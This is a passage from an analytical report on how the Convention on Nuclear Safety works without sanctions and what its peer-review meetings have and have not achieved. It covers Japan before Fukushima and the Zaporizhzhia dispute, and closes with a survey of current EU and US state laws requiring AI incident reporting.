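They found both kinds, but in different amounts from one review to another. None of the policy area, the host organisation or the participants' expertise explained the differences. This casts doubt on the common claim that the Convention's reviews have force because nuclear engineers respect each other's judgement. Asking a good question about a reactor may well require expertise. But if the same pattern holds in nuclear safety, assembling experts is not enough to create pressure, and how the parties design and run the review probably matters more.

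The study relies on what participants said about pressure, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a policy. A delegate who felt thoroughly criticised at a meeting may fail to persuade anyone at home, while another who felt no pressure in a friendly discussion may return with a better rule to copy. To test the Convention in the same way, researchers would need to question delegates soon after a meeting and then follow particular findings through national budgets and regulations for several years.

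## Why the Convention has no sanctions, and the attempts to tighten it

Compliance depends heavily on peer pressure, because the other parties have nothing stronger to use on a government that ignores the Convention.

### What is missing

The Convention gives nobody the right to inspect a plant, and the IAEA's voluntary review missions take place outside it. It also has no committee to examine suspected breaches. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, has an implementation committee that considers cases of non-compliance and recommends a response. The Convention gives no court jurisdiction over disputes, and it sets no penalties, such as fines, loss of voting rights or a ban on buying nuclear equipment. The Contracting Parties recorded that thirteen of them submitted no national report for the 2026 meeting, and all thirteen remain full members. Under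 Article 33, a party can leave on a year's notice.

The Convention text published by the IAEA provides only for consultation when parties disagree. Article 29 sets no deadline for it, appoints no mediator and gives no next step if it fails. A party that does not want to wait for the next review meeting must persuade a majority of the others to support an extraordinary one, which must then be held within six months. Two states that have both accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice might still be able to take a dispute there under their own declarations to the court, rather than under the Convention, since Article 29 does not expressly rule it out.

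Article 7 does require enforcement within each state. The NRC could propose a fine over Davis-Besse because American law gave it that power. A government that left its regulator without enforcement powers would breach Article 7, but the other parties could do no more about that than about a late national report.

### Why states chose an incentive convention

The German minister Klaus Töpfer first proposed the treaty at an IAEA conference in September 1991, according to draft instructions for the American delegation attached to Stoiber's 1994 memo to the NRC's commissioners, *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*. The conference also declared that safety should be "primarily enforced at national levels" (Jankowitsch and Flakus, *International convention on nuclear safety*).

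The most urgent concern was the older Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Many had no emergency core cooling system and no structure to contain a radioactive release, and many were in countries without an effective regulator. The negotiators had to decide whether a strict treaty or a mild one was more likely to make these reactors safer.

*Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), is the best record of what countries wanted from the Convention. GAO staff interviewed representatives of 24 countries during the negotiations. Twenty-one wanted general principles and opposed any international enforcement. The other three wanted binding technical standards and an international body to oversee the treaty, and two of them also wanted compulsory inspections, possibly by the IAEA. The auditors did not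 name the three, but said that none had nuclear power and all had neighbours that did. Only four of the 24 countries (Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal) had no reactors operating or under construction, so the three must have been among them.

The majority's main argument was sovereignty. They also had practical objections:

- Reactor designs varied too much for one set of detailed rules.
- Turning technical standards into treaty language would take years.
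- The United States feared that states would agree only on a "lowest common denominator", weaker than many national rules.
- Countries with dangerous reactors would not sign a treaty that someone could enforce against them.

Two of the three dissenting countries rejected the American argument. They said that Western plants already exceeded the proposed standards and that a binding minimum was meant to bring the worst plants up to it. This was a good answer, since a minimum standard does not stop anyone from doing better. The argument about signatures was harder to answer because, according to Stoiber, some governments worried that they would be "automatically in violation" as soon as they signed.

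At their second meeting, in October 1992, the experts agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character". Jankowitsch-Prevor, in an article first printed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 54* (1994), explains that "incentive" meant encouragement or emulation, not a material reward. The negotiators had trouble finding a way to verify compliance without weakening the principle of national responsibility. They accepted the argument that states' enlightened self-interest, reinforced by their peers, would be stronger than any outside control.

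The American government also opposed proposals for material incentives. Pakistan wanted suppliers to have a duty to provide safety technology throughout a plant's life, and the American delegation's draft instructions were to oppose it. Senator Bob Graham introduced a resolution supporting an international ban on nuclear plant exports to any country that had not agreed to abide by the convention. The ban would have been a real sanction, which supplier countries could have applied without inspectors or a court. Stoiber replied that the treaty should help countries reach an acceptable level of safety, not necessarily punish them for falling short.

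More modest forms of supervision failed too. Some delegations that opposed binding standards were willing to use standards as a yardstick in the peer review, but others, including the United States, were not, and the January 1993 meeting reached no agreement. The American delegation also had instructions to object if the IAEA asked to check national reports for completeness and consistency. According to the instructions, American participation could be in question if states without nuclear power used their votes to reopen the main compromises.

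Stoiber told the commissioners in May 1994 that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator. His statement is hard to reconcile with the positions of the three countries in the GAO interviews, unless they had given up by then. Either way, the states with reactors had prevailed. In June, representatives of 84 countries adopted the text without a vote.

The mild treaty attracted the countries it was designed for. By April 1995, 57 countries had signed, though only three had ratified, according to the US State Department. Russia, Ukraine, Bulgaria, Lithuania, Slovakia, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Armenia, all of which have run Soviet-designed reactors, are now parties. Nobody can know how many would have joined a stricter treaty, but Russia and Ukraine alone had so many of these reactors that a treaty without them would have missed much of its purpose.

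The director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division told the auditors that opponents of nuclear power could easily regard the Convention as weak. His deputy thought it technically flawed unless it dealt with the reactors that people were worried about. Article 6 of the final text covers existing plants but doesn't set the upgrading deadlines that some critics had wanted.

### Compulsory reviews after Fukushima

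The Fukushima accident reopened the argument over tightening the Convention. It happened in a rich democracy with an established regulator, so the problem was no longer confined to old Soviet designs.

In June 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that the agency's experts review one reactor in ten over three years, choosing the reactors at random. There were about 440 operating reactors, so this meant roughly 15 reviews a year, while the IAEA had typically managed five or six new OSART missions a year. Random selection would have given every operator a reason to prepare, including those that would never have invited a team. Switzerland was among the governments that wanted international reviews to be compulsory.

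Opponents, including several countries with large nuclear programmes, replied that safety was a national responsibility and that outside reviews should not obscure this. Their concern about accountability was reasonable, because a regulator might become less careful if it believed the IAEA was checking its plants. But a review every few years is a poor substitute for a resident inspector, and the same countries praised the missions when they were voluntary.

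The IAEA's members adopted an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that September. The plan dropped the random reviews and, as a compromise, said states were "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" missions. It also expected every country with nuclear plants to host at least one OSART mission within three years. Tonhauser, Wetherall and Thiele report in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2022 textbook that by 2013, 15 of the 31 countries with plants had none scheduled. Demand later recovered, and they describe requests for the IAEA's reviews as high.

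The parties to the Convention held an extraordinary meeting in August 2012 to consider the lessons of the accident. Russia and Switzerland had proposed amendments, but the parties adopted neither proposal. Instead, they revised their guidelines and set up a working group on the Convention's effectiveness and transparency. One result is that national reports now describe the IAEA missions a country has hosted and what it did about their findings. Reviewers can therefore ask why a country has never invited a team, although invitations remain voluntary. In 2023 the parties again "encouraged" one another to invite missions regularly.

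### The Swiss amendment

Switzerland then made a narrower proposal that dropped compulsory reviews and concentrated on Article 18, which covers design and construction. Plants would have to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off the site. The same objectives would be applied to existing plants to identify and carry out appropriate improvements.

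Article 32 makes any amendment difficult. The steps are:

1. A party proposes the text, which the others must receive at least 90 days before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The meeting can adopt the text by consensus. Failing that, it can send it to a diplomatic conference by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Abstentions count as votes, so in effect they count against.
3. The conference meets within a year and seeks consensus. If it finds none, it needs two-thirds of all the parties, so staying away also counts against the text.
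4. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and then only for those that have done so.

With today's 98 parties, the last step in amending the Convention would take 74 ratifications. Any 25 of the 37 parties with nuclear plants could therefore block an amendment by declining to ratify it. An amendment could also fail because too few of the 61 parties without plants got round to ratifying it, since a rule about reactor design would change little for them.

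The Swiss proposal reached the third step. The review meeting of spring 2014 could not agree on it and voted to send it to a diplomatic conference, which met in Vienna on 9 February 2015.

Supporters, including many European governments, pointed out that the Convention obliged states to prevent accidents and mitigate their consequences but set no objective for how much contamination a plant's design should rule out. The Fukushima accident had forced tens of thousands of people from their homes, many for years. An objective that applied only to new reactors, they argued, would do nothing for people living near the several hundred existing ones.

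The United States was the most prominent opponent. It argued that ratification would take many years and leave parties with different obligations in the meantime, and that practical improvements should not wait for it. Opponents also feared that the wording would require expensive changes to older plants or expose them to legal challenge. That fear was hard to reconcile with the argument about delay, since an amendment that would not take effect for a decade posed no immediate threat to any reactor. The point about different obligations was sounder, because Article 32 would have produced them. Opponents could add that Article 6 already required "all reasonably practicable improvements" to existing plants, at least when a state first joined.

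### The Vienna Declaration and its standing

The conference agreed by consensus on the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of adopting the amendment. The declaration was a political statement that needed no ratification and took effect immediately. The first of its three principles sets the objective for new plants, the second deals with existing ones, and the third calls for national rules to take account of the IAEA safety standards. The table compares the first two with the Swiss text and with the European Union law adopted in July 2014.

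| Text | New plants | Existing plants | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss amendment | Prevent accidents; avoid releases causing long-term contamination off the site | The same objectives, used to find and make appropriate improvements | Would have bound parties that ratified it |
| Vienna Declaration | Prevent accidents; mitigate such releases; avoid early releases and those large enough to need long-term protective measures | Regular safety assessments; reasonably practicable or achievable improvements made in good time | None of its own |
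| EU directive as amended in 2014 | Prevent accidents; avoid early releases and large ones | The same objective as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements made in good time | Binds member states, before a court |

The technical content is similar in all three, so the dispute in Vienna was largely about legal force. A lawyer could argue that the declaration has some indirect legal effect, because a later agreement between the parties can help to interpret a treaty. But the declaration describes its principles as guidance, so it is hard to establish a breach from them.

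The parties did connect the declaration to the peer review. At the 2017 meeting they reviewed the technical criteria that each country used to apply the principles, and agreed that national reports should continue to reflect them. In 2023 they found that every country operating nuclear plants had done this in its national report except one, which they did not name. That country explained its position in its presentation.

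The 2026 summary is vaguer: the Contracting Parties wrote that national reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles, but gave no number and mentioned no exceptions. They also wrote that they had reaffirmed the principles in 2023, whereas in the 2023 summary they attributed the reaffirmation to the 2017 meeting. The declaration has clearly become a standard heading in national reports, but the evidence comes from states describing their own conduct, so it is less clear whether the declaration has made any operator modify a reactor.

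No party appears to have revived the idea of sanctions. In 2026 the parties worried that many of them were meeting only some of their reporting duties. In response, they requested more training from the IAEA's secretariat and a meeting timetable that allows for absences. They also decided to survey how well the process works, tidy up its rules and discuss which new types of reactor the Convention should cover.

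### Euratom's enforceable version

The European Union made many of the Convention's obligations enforceable in court. Euratom, which has the same member states as the EU, adopted a nuclear safety directive in 2009 and amended it in 2014, after the Fukushima accident. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own national law.

Under the amended directive, national law must require licence holders to report events "with a potential impact on nuclear safety" to the regulator, and to record and evaluate important operating experience from their own plants and elsewhere. Because of the word "potential", it is easier to argue that the directive covers some near misses than that Article 19 of the Convention does.

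Peer review is compulsory too. At least every ten years, each member state must assess its own regulator and legal framework and invite foreign experts to review them. At least every six years, the member states also examine one technical topic together. The first of these reviews covered ageing plants, and the second, which Switzerland joined voluntarily, covered fire protection. Because every country answers the same questions, the results are much easier to compare than those of a Country Group.

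If a member state fails to carry out the directive, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can start infringement proceedings. It first writes to the government, then issues a formal opinion, and can then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In its first judgment, the court normally only declares that the state has broken the law. If the state still does not comply, the Commission can return to the court and ask for a fine. But the court can impose a fine in its first judgment if a government never told the Commission how it put a directive into national law.

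The clearest example comes from a related directive on radioactive waste, which required Italy to send the Commission its national programme for managing spent fuel and waste by August 2015. Italy missed the deadline. In July 2019 the court issued a binding ruling against it, and Italy adopted a programme that October, though the judgment may only have hastened work already under way. By contrast, a party that sends no national report under the Convention is only mentioned in the summary.

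The court's power is limited in practice, though, because the EU has no inspectorate for reactor safety and the Commission mostly works from laws and reports. The Commission could easily prove that a country had no rule on event reporting, but it would have much more trouble proving that a plant had hidden a failed pump, because it would depend on the national regulator for the evidence, as the Convention's reviewers do.

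In 2003 the European Commission proposed binding nuclear safety rules, with a role for itself in verifying compliance, but several governments, including Britain, Germany, Finland and Sweden, blocked the plan. The version that passed in 2009 left supervision with national regulators and drew heavily on the Convention and the IAEA's safety principles.

Euratom's legislation on nuclear safety could pass because the member states did not have to create a court to enforce it. They had accepted one in the 1950s as part of a much broader bargain that included trade and farming, and a government that defied the court over nuclear safety would have put that bargain at risk. The Euratom treaty also let the member states set radiation protection standards by qualified majority, so no single country had a veto. In 2002, in a case about Euratom's membership of the Convention, the court held that Euratom's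 powers extended to matters covered by several of the Convention's articles, including Article 19. This removed much of the doubt about whether Euratom could legislate on the safety of plants.

The EU had even more influence over countries that wanted to join. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed in their accession treaties to close a total of eight Soviet-designed reactors, and had shut the last by the end of 2009. The EU helped pay for decommissioning. The Convention's drafters had been most worried about reactors of this kind, but the parties to the Convention could not offer anything like EU membership, or as much money, in return for closing them.

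## What the review meetings have achieved and where they have failed

Without such incentives, the Convention's results depend on how well the review works. A country may take part without facing a serious examination, and even a serious examination may not lead it to change anything. Attendance is the easiest to measure, followed by the seriousness of the examination and then changes in conduct.

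### Who takes part

The table compares the last three review meetings. The 2017 figures come from *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (Jammal, 2017). Ramzi Jammal, who presided over that meeting, is a senior official at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Canada's regulator. The 2023 and 2026 figures come from the Contracting Parties' summary reports for those years. A dash means that Jammal's report gives no figure.

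| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | 80 | 91 | 98 |
| Attended | 77 | 81 | 87 |
| Sent no national report | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Sent a report late | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 21 | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | – | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Answered on time | – | 4,896 | 5,246 |
| Answered late | – | 144 | 156 |
| Not answered | – | 72 | 79 |
| Challenges | – | 201 | 164 |
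| Suggestions | – | 61 | 57 |
| Areas of Good Performance | – | 241 | 207 |
| Good Practices | 4 | 15 | 22 |

Attendance at the review meetings was 89% in both 2023 and 2026, close to the level in 2008, when 55 of 61 parties came (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties*, 2008). The 96% attendance in 2017 looks like an exception.

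Reporting has got worse since 2017, partly because of new members. Thirteen parties sent no report in 2026, and six of them had joined too late to be among the 80 parties in 2017. Of the other seven, six sent a report in 2017, and the seventh, Libya, has sent none for four cycles in a row.

Jammal made participation one of his main aims in 2017. He wrote letters, arranged meetings and diplomatic approaches, and offered parties help with drafting. In slides about the IAEA-hosted meeting, he reported writing again afterwards to congratulate parties that had started to meet their obligations and to raise concerns with the governments and regulators of parties that had stayed away or sent only a local diplomat. The good figures for 2017 suggest that this personal attention worked, but they come from a single meeting and the improvement did not last.

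Between 2017 and 2026, the Convention grew from 80 to 98 parties, but the number that presented their reports to their Country Group rose by only about five. In 2017, at most 74 parties presented, while three others attended the meeting but not their group's sessions. In 2026, 79 parties presented, while eight others came to Vienna but gave no presentation.

The absences matter less for safety than the totals suggest. None of the 13 parties that sent no report in 2026 runs a nuclear power plant or is among the three that the parties listed as building their first. A special session in 2017 covered why countries without plants take part less. Jammal's report lists the main reasons as weak government support, poor understanding of what the Convention requires, the lack of an independent regulator and a shortage of qualified staff. A country with these problems may have trouble writing a report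 even if its government wants to.

China and Bangladesh are more worrying cases. China was the only one of the 11 late reporters with nuclear plants, and it has one of the world's largest fleets. Canada still managed to send China written questions, though Nigeria's report arrived too late for Canada to review. Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, sent its report on time and attended, but did not respond to the written questions it received. In 2023 it attended the meeting but missed its Country Group session. Bangladesh has now avoided part of the review at two meetings in a row, although a country about to start its first reactor has more to gain from foreign questions than most.

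### How hard the reviewers look

In 2026, 65 parties asked all 5,481 questions, an average of 84 each, and the other 33 asked none. Canada asked 254, according to the CNSC's *Overview of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a staff presentation to the regulator's commissioners. Ukraine asked 276, according to a joint statement that Euratom and 26 EU countries made to the review meeting at the IAEA. Together, these two countries asked almost a tenth of the total. France's regulator, ASNR, drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries, according to its *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Only 85 parties had sent a report, so the French read nearly all of them.

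The examination therefore relies heavily on regulators with enough staff to read other countries' reports. Most of the parties that asked no questions have no nuclear plants and either a small regulator or none. Mexico was the only one of the 33 with an operating plant. Armenia, which also has an operating plant, asked no questions in 2023.

Parties answered 96% of the questions on time at each of the last two meetings, but according to the 2023 summary, some of these answers lacked "technical substance". The summary does not give a number, and the parties reminded one another to reply properly. The 2026 summary repeats neither the complaint nor the reminder, so the answers may have improved, or the parties may have decided not to mention the problem.

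Jammal's unusually frank account of the 2017 meeting describes several problems with its sessions. Some countries gave presentations very similar to their 2014 ones. Diplomats from the local missions presented for Mexico, Peru and Niger, without enough technical support to answer questions well. In Peru's case, the regulator had stayed at home because of a natural disaster. Some groups put off finalising their Country Review Reports until the end of the day, after some members had left. The officers decided that the guidelines required no quorum, so the agreement of those still present was enough.

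The oral questioning seems to have weakened since. In 2017 and 2023, every party that presented its report received questions in its group, but in 2026 only "most" did. CNSC staff also listed the reduced session times among the changes that had "experienced issues". The sessions generally finished on time, but reviewers may still not have had enough time.

The CNSC's staff went further and described the peer review as "not always robust" because, for example, countries sometimes draft their own Challenges. Their criticism deserves some weight because Canada is one of the most active participants and they strongly support the process overall. A Challenge that a country drafts for itself may still be accurate and important, but it is hardly evidence that foreign reviewers found something the country had missed.

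### Findings that depend on the group

In 2023 the parties noted that inconsistency between Country Groups was a recurring problem, and in 2026 they acknowledged that the new checklists had not solved it.

The number of Good Practices accepted depends heavily on the reviewers. In 2017 the groups challenged every candidate, moved most to the new category of Areas of Good Performance and accepted only four. They accepted 15 in 2023, two of which were identical, and 22 in 2026. The totals don't show whether countries have become more inventive or the groups have become easier to satisfy.

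Comparing countries by their findings is also unreliable, because different groups review them. In 2026 France, Canada and Switzerland were in three separate groups. France received one Good Practice and nine Areas of Good Performance, and its regulator reported two "key issues", which appear to be its Challenges. Canada received two Good Practices, six Areas of Good Performance and one new Challenge. Switzerland received four Areas of Good Performance, one new Challenge and no Good Practice. One of France's Areas of Good Performance was for using artificial intelligence to go through the follow-up letters after inspections and another was for its commitment to OSART missions, and a different group might not have singled out either.

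The fall in Challenges from 201 to 164 is also hard to interpret. The 2023 meeting combined two review cycles because the pandemic had prevented the 2020 meeting, so the groups had more material to work with. The sessions in 2026 were also shorter. Either difference could explain the fall without any improvement in safety.

### Whether findings have changed anything

Canada has one of the best public records for following a finding from one meeting to the next. It publishes its Country Review Report as well as the questions it received, and the CNSC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS) Questions and Answers for Canada*, which covers the 2023 meeting, even sorts them by the country that asked. The CNSC's 2026 presentation gives the status of each Challenge:

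| Challenge to Canada, in paraphrase | Status after the 2026 meeting |
|---|---|
| Approve and implement the revision of Ontario's nuclear emergency plan | Closed |
| Improve the regulator's capacity to assess licence applications for other nuclear technologies | Closed |
| Update the guidance on criteria for protective action in an emergency, and reflect it in provincial plans | Open |
| Coordinate federal departments so that developers know the process and timetable for environmental assessments | Open |
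| Complete the actions that followed an independent assessment of the regulator's safety culture | New |

Ontario's emergency plan comes closest to a documented effect on safety. The Challenge concerned a specific document, Canada acted, and a group of other states agreed that the matter was closed. But the Challenge's wording implies that a revision already existed and only needed approval and implementation. The newest Challenge is similarly for Canada to finish work that an earlier assessment had recommended. In both cases the review gave Canada a date by which to report progress, which may have sped up the work, but the reviewers did not originate it.

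The Challenge on environmental assessments is odd for another reason. Its stated purpose is to give developers more certainty, which may be good administration but does not obviously remedy a safety weakness.

Canada's earlier record is similar. The Government of Canada (2010) reported that the industry and the CNSC had addressed all seven Challenges from the 2008 meeting, and the Government of Canada (2022) reported addressing two from the 2014 meeting. The CNSC's 2023 Country Review Report lists those two as closed, along with three Challenges and a Suggestion from 2017. The 2014 Challenges therefore took nine years to close formally, partly because of the cancelled meeting.

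Other countries also follow up their findings. *Presentation of Hungary at the 7th Review Meeting* (Petőfi, 2017), the regulator's slides for Hungary's Country Group, has a section on the regulator's response to earlier Challenges and Suggestions. Sweden's *7th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2017) has one too. The procedure for bringing findings back to the next meeting works, at least for countries with established regulators.

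It is much harder to find a case in which a review finding made a government do something it would otherwise have refused. The closest example on budgets is the extra staff at Switzerland's regulator, for which the Convention's reviewers were not solely responsible. In 2008 the parties reported that some of them had passed or amended laws to strengthen their regulators. They did not attribute these changes to the review, and in European countries the changes had other obvious causes, including EU accession and an effort by western European regulators to harmonise their rules.

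Clear cases may be lacking partly because findings do not reliably reach the people with the power to act on them. In closing remarks published by the CNSC, Jammal suggested in 2017 that delegates share their Country Review Reports with the parts of government that had ratified the Convention, which implies that some delegations were not already doing so.

### Findings about operating experience

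The parties have discussed event reporting and learning at review meetings mostly in general terms. In 2008 they agreed that lessons from events had "significantly contributed to enhanced safety performance" and said that regulators and operators planned to improve their systems further, but they gave no figures or examples.

The most direct finding came in 2014, when the parties identified five challenges that the Fukushima accident raised for all of them. One was how to make better use of operating and regulatory experience and of international peer reviews. Every party was supposed to report on this challenge in 2017, and most parties with nuclear plants did so explicitly. They described initiatives such as sharing more experience and giving a bigger role to owners' groups, in which companies with the same type of reactor exchange information.

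The parties then agreed in 2017 that they no longer needed to report separately on the five challenges, since IAEA reviews and the ordinary chapters of the national reports covered them. They acknowledged that the challenges were "not yet fully resolved". The parties did not choose operating experience as a common issue in 2017, 2023 or 2026. It remains part of the chapter on Article 19, but no country now has to explain specifically what it has done about the problem identified in 2014.

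France's Country Group commended it for using experience from the EPR, a large reactor developed in France and Germany, in the design of its successor. This is the only example from an individual country in the findings reported for 2026. It shows lessons being fed back into design, though it concerns building reactors as much as operating them. Canada received 161 written questions, including some on Article 19, but none of its five Challenges concerns event reporting. Most Country Review Reports are on the restricted website, so outsiders cannot count how many of the 164 Challenges or 57 Suggestions concern event reporting.

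No published case connects a finding to a shorter reporting deadline, a lower threshold or a better way of detecting unreported events. This is a significant gap in the evidence for using the Convention as a model for incident reporting.

### Japan before March 2011

Japan had taken part in four regular review meetings before the Fukushima accident. Its regulator, NISA, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Article 8 gave the reviewers a clear reason to ask about this arrangement, and they could see it on an organisation chart without inspecting a plant.

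At the last of those meetings, in April 2008, the parties did identify this type of problem, writing that in some countries the separation between the regulator and the promoters of nuclear energy "may not be fully effective" and that the matter "requires further attention". They also reported "a high degree of compliance" with the Convention and found that plants' safety performance appeared to remain satisfactory.

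The parties named no country, so the sentence does not prove that they warned Japan. The debate in Japan's Country Group was confidential, and the public summary does not include what its members asked about NISA. NISA was still inside the ministry when the tsunami struck almost three years later. The government replaced it with a more independent regulator only in September 2012, after the accident had discredited NISA.

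None of the possible explanations reflects well on the review. Japan's peers may have pressed it on its regulator's independence without effect, or they may have overlooked one of the easiest weaknesses to see. They may also have asked and received a reassuring answer. The Convention requires an effective separation of functions but does not expressly require a separate ministry, so Japan could have argued that an agency within the ministry was independent enough. The reviewers could have done little to disprove this because, as the parties acknowledged in 2008, they had to rely on each country to give accurate and complete information.

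The case does not prove that a better review would have prevented the accident, because a fully independent regulator might also have underestimated the tsunami. The parties said in 2008 that checking individual plants was not their task, so it would be unfair to blame them for failing to notice that a sea wall was too low. But their review did cover the regulator's independence, and the Convention's own summary had called for further attention to it.

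### The Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in south-eastern Ukraine in March 2022. At the 2023 review meeting, an unnamed party, plainly Ukraine, said that armed conflict allowed it to fulfil its commitments only partially. In 2026, Ukraine gave the loss of the plant as the reason.

Russia claims the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant as its own. Nebenzia's *Letter dated 26 March 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (2025) forwarded to the UN Security Council a Russian foreign ministry statement that described the plant as a Russian facility and ruled out transferring it to Ukraine or anyone else. That December, Russia's nuclear regulator issued a ten-year operating licence for the first reactor, according to Atom Media's *Zaporozhskaya Nuclear Power Plant Receives Rostechnadzor License to Operate Unit 1* (2025), a Russian nuclear industry press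 release. The head of the regulator called the licence "a legal and technical confirmation" concerning the plant's safety. Russia then stated in its national report under the Convention that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction.

Many other parties rejected this. In a joint statement, Euratom and the 26 EU countries condemned the Russian claim and cited the UN General Assembly's resolution of October 2022, which declared the attempted annexation of the region invalid. Eleven countries, including Ukraine, Canada and Japan, aligned themselves with the statement. The IAEA also complies with the resolution, according to its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025). Shortly before the meeting, ENSREG and WENRA, two groups of European regulators, had accused Russia in their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine’s civil nuclear installations* (2026) of deliberately compromising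 principles laid down in the Convention.

In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government argued that only Ukraine could report on the plant and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting. It said that a report from a state that neither lawfully owns nor regulates a plant undermines the whole review. The UK relied on Article 4, which concerns each party's duty to implement the Convention through national law. Article 2 gives the argument a firmer basis, since it defines a party's nuclear installations as those "under its jurisdiction". The dispute is about who has jurisdiction, and the Convention gives nobody the power to decide that.

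The consequences for event reporting are severe. The joint statement lists ten articles that Russia prevents Ukraine from fulfilling, including Article 19, under which it mentions operating procedures, technical support and operating limits, but not incident reporting. Yet Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site or oversee it directly. If a safety system fails there, the people running the plant presumably report to the Russian regulator that licensed it. Most other parties recognise only the Ukrainian regulator's authority over the plant, and that regulator may have to learn of the failure some other way. IAEA experts are present at the plant, but under arrangements separate from the Convention.

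Canada and its allies still tried to use the review. CNSC staff say they followed a joint strategy to raise the safety consequences of the invasion in several Country Groups, and helped get their concerns into some Country Review Reports and the summary. The president and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, urged delegates to keep the meeting technical, and Grossi thought geopolitical matters belonged in other forums. ASNR reports that much of the second week's debate over the summary was about Ukraine, with states taking opposing positions.

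The summary needed consensus, so both Russia and Ukraine had to accept it. It leaves the competing statements to the president's report and does not record a rejection of Russia's reporting. In 2023 the parties included a section on "the extraordinary circumstances in Ukraine", but the corresponding heading in 2026 refers only to armed conflicts in general. The EU countries still welcomed the summary's mention of the situation.

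Critics of Russia's conduct could say more in statements that did not require consensus. After the 2023 meeting, 41 parties signed a statement condemning Russia's conduct, which the UK government published as *Ukraine* (2023). The statement put these governments' views on record, but the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant remained under Russian control.

The parties failed to settle which government was entitled to report on the occupied nuclear plant. The review relies on each state's account of its own installations and has no procedure for two states that claim the same one. It would be unreasonable to count the occupation itself as a failure of the review, since no peer review could have made an army leave the plant, and a court ruling might not have done so either.

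### The case for the process

The CNSC's staff describe the review process as a way for countries to learn from one another and to see the state of nuclear safety worldwide. Its defenders mostly do not claim that it forces governments to act. The staff examined all 22 Good Practices from 2026, found several of interest to Canada, and use Canada's national report as a reference for their own work. ASNR's president used the fortnight in Vienna to meet his American, Chinese and Ukrainian counterparts. The count of findings includes none of this, so it probably understates what the meetings achieve.

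This is a reasonable defence, and it fits the parties' 2008 statement that taking note of successive improvements was an important objective of the review. But it changes the claim. A meeting where willing regulators learn from each other can be worthwhile without having much influence on an unwilling one, and Japan before 2011 was a case where that influence was needed.

Defenders can also reply that self-assessment should work this way, with countries drafting their own Challenges. A regulator that admits a weakness before foreign experts point it out is behaving well. This reply is partly right, but it depends on the regulator wanting to find the weakness.

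Grossi told the 2026 meeting that the process was indispensable, especially for countries starting or considering a nuclear programme. These countries have the most to learn, and the meetings give them access to experts they could not otherwise easily question. Bangladesh's record shows that they may not take full advantage of the process.

The parties could test the claim about learning fairly easily by asking each regulator which practices it has adopted from another country's report and what changed as a result. But the survey they agreed on in 2026 is to focus on the procedural changes made in the latest cycle.

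## Reporting duties for AI incidents as they stand

Article 19 could be short because much of what it relied on already existed. Nuclear plants had licence holders, most licence holders had a regulator, and countries had been exchanging event reports through the IRS for more than a decade. An AI treaty with the same wording would need equivalents of all three. By December 2026, a few laws required AI developers to report incidents to a government body, but governments had set up very little for sharing incident reports with one another.

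| Law | Who reports, to whom | What counts | First report due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to a national authority | Four kinds of serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies on paper since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a very powerful general-purpose model, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
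| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developer, to a new state office | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### The European Union

The AI Act has separate reporting duties for finished products and for the models they are built on. Article 73 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*) covers providers of "high-risk" systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report incidents to a market surveillance authority, the kind of national body that also deals with unsafe machinery.

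The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes the definition fairly broad, but the harm has to happen. If a hospital's AI system recommended a lethal dose and a nurse noticed in time, the provider would probably have nothing to report, whereas the IAEA's definition of an event would include the near miss. DLA Piper adds that companies have criticised the definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague.

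The provider has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but must report sooner if it has already established a probable link to its system. It can send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate and take corrective action. The national authority must notify the European Commission immediately. Information can therefore spread within the EU, but Article 73 does not require anyone to share the lessons with other countries.

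Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The law also postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and without those it is hard to tell who has to report.

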